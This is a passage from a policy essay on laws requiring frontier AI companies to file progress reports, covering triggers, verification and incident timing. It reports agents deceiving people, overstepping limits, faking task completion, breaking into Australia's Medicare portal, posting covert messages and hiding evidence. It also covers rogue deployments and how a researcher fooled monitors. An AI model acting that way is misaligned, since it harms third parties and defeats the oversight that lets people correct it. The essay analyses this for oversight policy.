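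Published scores can also change after a launch. The Next Web cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five of the metrics in its announcement, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and an outside specialist agreed that late changes are routine. A regulator using these scores would have to specify the model version and test date.

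Benchmarks become outdated much faster than statutes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Legislators who chose a 50% threshold that month would have thought it demanding, but Astra passed it in early September. Once several models score close to 100%, the test can no longer show which is more advanced. ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It did not claim that Astra was AGI, partly because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It is already considering what its next benchmark should measure.

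### Three imagined companies

The triggers give very different results for companies that a reporting law might plausibly encounter.

A large laboratory spends $8 billion on AI over three years and trains a model with 10^27 operations, but its executives never mention AGI. A firm with 30 employees has spent $20 million and trained its largest model with 10^24 operations, and it promises on its website to deliver AGI by 2030. A third company spends $5 million adapting an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that another developer trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company adds 10^24 operations of further training, builds a harness and sells the result as a research agent.

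| Would it have to report? | Large laboratory | Small firm | Adapting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent to build AGI | No | Yes | No |
| More than 10^26 training operations | Yes | No | Depends on how the law treats modified models |
| More than $1 billion spent in three years | Yes | No | No |
| Measured capability | Probably, once someone tests the model | Probably not | Quite possibly, depending on the harness |

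A law based on intent would wrongly cover the 30-person firm with a modest model and exempt the laboratory. A threshold based on computing or spending would correct this. The small firm would then not have to report, which seems acceptable until it finds a much more efficient method. A capability trigger could cover it at that point, although the firm would already have the model.

The adapting firm is the hardest case. California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, so the adapted model is clearly above 10^26. But the firm could argue that it is not a frontier developer, because it supplied less than 1% of the training. The U.S. Senate bill prevents that argument by covering anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system.

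The bill does not define "substantially", and the share of computing would be a poor guide to it. Nvidia's result suggests that a new harness can greatly change a model's performance without further training. The government also could not rely on the original developer to report what the adapting firm had done. The developer may know nothing about the research agent, and if it is foreign, an American agency may have no practical way to question it.

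A law could require a report from any company that meets one of several tests. Tests based on computing power and spending would identify the largest developers before they finish a model, and a capability test would cover smaller firms and firms that modify other companies' models. Officials could ask in the report whether a company intends to build AGI, since a vague answer there would not excuse it from filing.

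### Whether the law should mention AGI

Congress could leave out the term "AGI" and name the capabilities that concern it, since none of the workable triggers depends on the term. Existing laws do something similar when they refer to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A statute might extend this approach by drawing on the list of advanced systems in Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes AI systems that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, sustain themselves indefinitely, or conduct all AI research without people.

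Some of these capabilities could arrive before AGI, so a law that took effect only once AGI arrived might apply too late. A company could report on each named capability without joining the argument about general intelligence. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, which had a strong financial interest in knowing when AGI arrived, chose a contract that no longer depended on it.

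But a list covers only the capabilities its drafters thought of. No list of dangerous capabilities includes skill at unfamiliar puzzle games, so a company could reasonably say nothing about it. Yet scores on such games rose from under 1% in May to 62.7% in September, on the harness that allows a fair comparison, which suggests that models had become much better at learning unfamiliar things. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change". Such an improvement could affect every capability on the list and others that nobody has thought to add.

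Congress would not need to define AGI, because a law can use one set of facts to decide who reports and another to decide what they report. The law could use computing, spending and named capabilities to determine which companies must file. The reports could include broad measures of progress, such as benchmark profiles and time horizons, alongside measures of research automation. If the measures became outdated, the agency could replace them without reconsidering which companies the law covers.

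## Checking whether a report is true and arrives in time

A reporting law could cover the right companies and require the right information but still produce bad reports. A company might lie, for example by reporting a training run at half its real size. It might tell the truth but leave out something important, as Anthropic did when its public August report omitted how close its research was to doubling in speed. Or it might not know what its own systems have done. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the company's security team didn't document the breach until nearly eight weeks later.

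Lies may well be the rarest of these failures, because a company can usually mislead by omission at much lower legal risk.

### Which checks catch which failure

| Check | False statement | Misleading omission | Company does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access | Good, if they see original data | Good, if they can publish what is missing | Fair, within the scope the company agrees to |
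| Licensed assessors | Good | Depends on what the law tells them to assess | Fair |
| Audits of internal records | Good for counts and dates | Poor, unless the form asks the right question | Poor, if nobody logged the event |
| Protected whistleblowers | Good | Good | Poor, although staff may know things that executives do not |
| Compute records | Good for the size of training runs | Can expose a run that the company left out | Poor |
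| Penalties for false statements | Good, once somebody finds the lie | Only if the law covers misleading omissions | None |

Compute records are useful because a large training run leaves traces outside the company's own files, such as cloud bills and electricity use. The imaginary cluster in the earlier example would perform about 10^27 operations in 96 days. If its owner reported a single run of 2 × 10^26 operations over that period, inspectors could ask what the other four-fifths of the computing was used for. The explanation might be innocent, such as serving customers on the same chips. Inspectors also can't tell from these records what the finished model can do.

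Auditors who read internal records can check more, but only if the records are complete. Companies can no longer assume they are. In an October post listed in its *Updates*, the nonprofit METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

If a company must report only what it knows and faces heavy penalties for mistakes, it has a reason not to search its logs too closely. A law would therefore need to require companies to search their logs as well as report what they find.

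### METR's report on four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the fullest test of outside checking so far. It covered models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. METR is judging its own work, but no other published assessment seems to have had comparable access to four rival companies at once.

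METR tested each company's most capable internal models and could read their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The companies also gave METR unpublished information, including how they used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without people's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were capable of this, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

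METR measured capability with four of its own benchmarks and two others. It also set the agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to finding a way to imitate sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

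For evidence of motive, METR collected incidents from published system cards, its own tests, and the companies' private reports. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it had tried to conceal this. On difficult tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

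METR's work on safeguards was the most hands-on. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, while an AI agent would have to plan in its chain of thought, which monitors could read. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the notes, and concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

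METR found it plausible that internal agents had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It concluded they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR did not verify everything itself. It relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and on their descriptions of most of the monitoring systems. It also gave weight to the absence of some kinds of incident, which is only as reassuring as the companies' efforts to find them. Those efforts could be poor, and agents that cannot hide from an active investigation may still go unnoticed when there isn't one. In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator asked how the company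 had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks.

The companies also had some control over what the public learned. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. METR's main conclusions describe the companies collectively, which could conceal carelessness at one of them, so an agency would want the private reports too.

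Based on the project, METR thinks that assessing a company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to find misalignment than assessing each model at its public release. A fixed date for progress reports would suit that method well.

### How the companies have kept the September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has.

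Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

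CNA reports that model architecture remains off limits, while UA.News lists it among the subjects that Anthropic can redact. In its May report, METR relied on architectural information to establish that the leading models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If CNA's account is right, an evaluator with employee-level access might be unable to repeat this check, which was one of the most important in the report.

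Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators, who would receive more information and could publish without approval.

OpenAI started with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently reveal whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that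 affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
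- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the company's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

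None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so all four could miss a false statement about compliance. Apollo or METR might well discover misbehaviour that OpenAI had missed, however. OpenAI describes the assessments as a first phase, and thezvi hopes they will lead to broader access.

Even METR's team at Anthropic is small for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. Krell's firm sells security services, but Anthropic has tens of thousands of agents running internally, which supports his point.

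### What employees know

Employees can point out omissions that auditors did not ask about. The senator's letter to OpenAI cites a Time report in which an employee said the Hugging Face breach was a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is accurate, some staff knew of repeated incidents when the public knew of only one.

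Employees also have reason to be careful about sharing what they know. Thezvi writes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but even if they were, colleagues may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. All three researchers consider OpenAI's November terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They have an obvious grievance, but they know better than most outsiders where the company keeps its evidence.

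METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but an evaluator may be able to do little with what employees say. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it makes an evaluator bound by it a poor substitute for a whistleblower channel.

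California's special whistleblower protections are too narrow for a progress report, and New York's act has none. An engineer on the training team would know if the company had understated a run, and someone in finance would know if it had moved research costs into another budget. A federal law should protect anyone who takes evidence of a false or misleading report to the agency, including contractors and embedded evaluators. It should also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. This would put trade secrets at little extra risk, since the agency would already receive confidential reports.

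### The Medicare breach as a test of timing

OpenAI asked an internal agent about medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened on 18 June California time, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

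ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual private or financial data. OpenAI said its review found no sign that the agent had taken credentials, deleted anything or kept its access.

OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. The company found it while searching billions of old evaluation and training runs, in a review that began after the Hugging Face attack in July. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. In Australian time, 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, and another 29 before the email.

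The table compares the actual notice with the notice that several reporting rules would have required. It assumes that OpenAI first knew on 12 August, and it uses the quarterly dates that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024.

| Rule | Deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report, due in January | January 2027 | About four months later than the actual email |
| Quarterly report, due 15 July | 15 July 2026 | None, because OpenAI did not yet know |
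| Quarterly report, due 15 October | 15 October 2026 | Five weeks later than the actual email |
| 72 hours from the company's knowledge | 15 August 2026 | 26 days earlier than the actual email |
| 72 hours from the breach itself | 22 June 2026 | OpenAI would have missed the deadline without knowing it |

The 72-hour rule is clearly the best for an urgent warning, but it would have cut the delay by less than a third, and it might not have done even that. OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Under the FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard, the company could have argued in late August that it was still gathering the facts it needed, so the 72 hours had not begun.

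A law could avoid this argument by requiring a short preliminary notice as soon as a company finds evidence of unauthorized access, followed by a full account. OpenAI now seems to agree that early notice is better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites the company's statement that it had aimed to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

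No notice rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's discovery. A quarterly report might have done so if it had required the company to search its agents' logs first. A search that ended on 31 July could have warned Australia almost six weeks before the actual email. The search would have been expensive, but OpenAI carried out a similar one in response to the Hugging Face attack. An annual report would be too slow to warn anyone, but it could list how long each incident took to detect and then to report, so that officials could see whether a company was getting better at watching its own systems.

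The Australian government was also slow to handle the email. OpenAI sent it to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia read it. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Under a US reporting rule, the notice would have gone to an American official, who would then have had to warn the Australian government. CAISI has a small budget and might not have anyone reading its inbox overnight.

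Services Australia initially rated the breach "low" in impact, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. A company that used the agency's rating might have left the breach out of a report limited to serious incidents. A safer law would require companies to give notice whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and would leave the rating to officials.

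Officials may also want to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek a promise from OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to fix the portal, and a delay of a few days for that is reasonable. But a law that lets the company and the agency jointly decide when to tell the public about an incident gives both a way to avoid embarrassment.

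Services Australia could search its own logs to check that OpenAI's agent had done only what the company described. Most recipients of a progress report would lack such logs, and when an incident stays inside a company, nobody else has them. METR therefore wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR has already documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

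An outside investigation can still be too narrow if the company sets its limits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, objected that OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did this after a crash. Fortune (2026) used his comparison to call for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

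### How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already file annual reports that outside firms audit, so a progress report could borrow much from the rules for those reports. Executives could personally certify the report, as they do with financial accounts. Auditors could trace figures to original records instead of relying on summaries. If a company withholds records, its financial auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. METR's right to discuss redactions at Anthropic similarly lets readers know when a conclusion rests on something they can't see, a protection that the July pilot at OpenAI lacked.

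Rules about auditors' conflicts of interest also carry over to AI progress reports. Arthur Andersen was both auditor and consultant to Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, would have trouble meeting that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially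 or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but this standard is weaker than the letter's.

The comparison with financial auditing fails because AI progress is harder to measure consistently. If a company claims to have $10 million in cash, two competent auditors should reach the same answer. Evaluators of AI progress can't count on such agreement, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis.

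Many entries in a progress report therefore need different treatment from a company's accounts. Anthropic, for example, claims that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research. An auditor could confirm which records the company used, repeat the ratings with another model and check the sums, but couldn't certify that 26% was the right answer, because nobody has settled what counts as leading. The law should require auditors to certify dates, counts and computing totals. For estimates, it should require them only to give an opinion and to publish the range that other reasonable methods would give.

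Who pays the evaluator matters more when there is no accepted standard for the evaluation. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but an accountant who moves $50 million of sales into the wrong year to please a client has to break a rule. There may be no rule against an evaluator choosing a flattering baseline for the pace of AI progress. Licensing could exclude evaluators who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but it would not create a standard for them to follow.

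METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It recently raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026. METR has shown its independence, for example by finding that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating. But a company can still withdraw access from an evaluator it dislikes. Congress could remove that threat by charging the companies a fee and having the agency choose the auditors.

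Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where regulators permanently station examiners in the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, and the banks cannot choose or dismiss them, so the comparison supports a stronger arrangement than the one Anthropic has adopted.

### Companies' security concerns

Companies worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one laboratory could take its secrets to a rival. They also have to trust the evaluator's security. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's poorly protected server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. At around the same time, a software flaw exposed a database into which METR had accidentally put sensitive output from AI models. METR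 learned of the flaw from an independent researcher and believes the attackers never found it.

METR classes information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents as its most sensitive material, and a progress report would contain much of the same information. METR has no evidence that the attackers reached any of its most sensitive material, and it has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. METR (2026) had already described how it limits researchers to transcripts from models they have permission to see. These precautions are sensible, but the accidental exposure shows that they depend on people putting data in the right place.

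Bringing evaluators to the data is safer than sending the data to them. During the July pilot, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Government officials could likewise read the most sensitive parts of a progress report at the company and take away only their conclusions. The company would have to keep an unaltered copy for later inspection, because officials could not otherwise prove that it had misled them. Evaluators could also wait for an agreed period before joining a competitor, although that might discourage good people from taking the job.

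Access also takes staff time, because employees have to explain systems and arrange permissions. It would take more if several evaluators and agencies asked for the same material. A company could reduce this work by appointing one team to deal with all of them. That team should not control whom evaluators can interview, because an employee with bad news may not want to ask the team for permission to speak to them.
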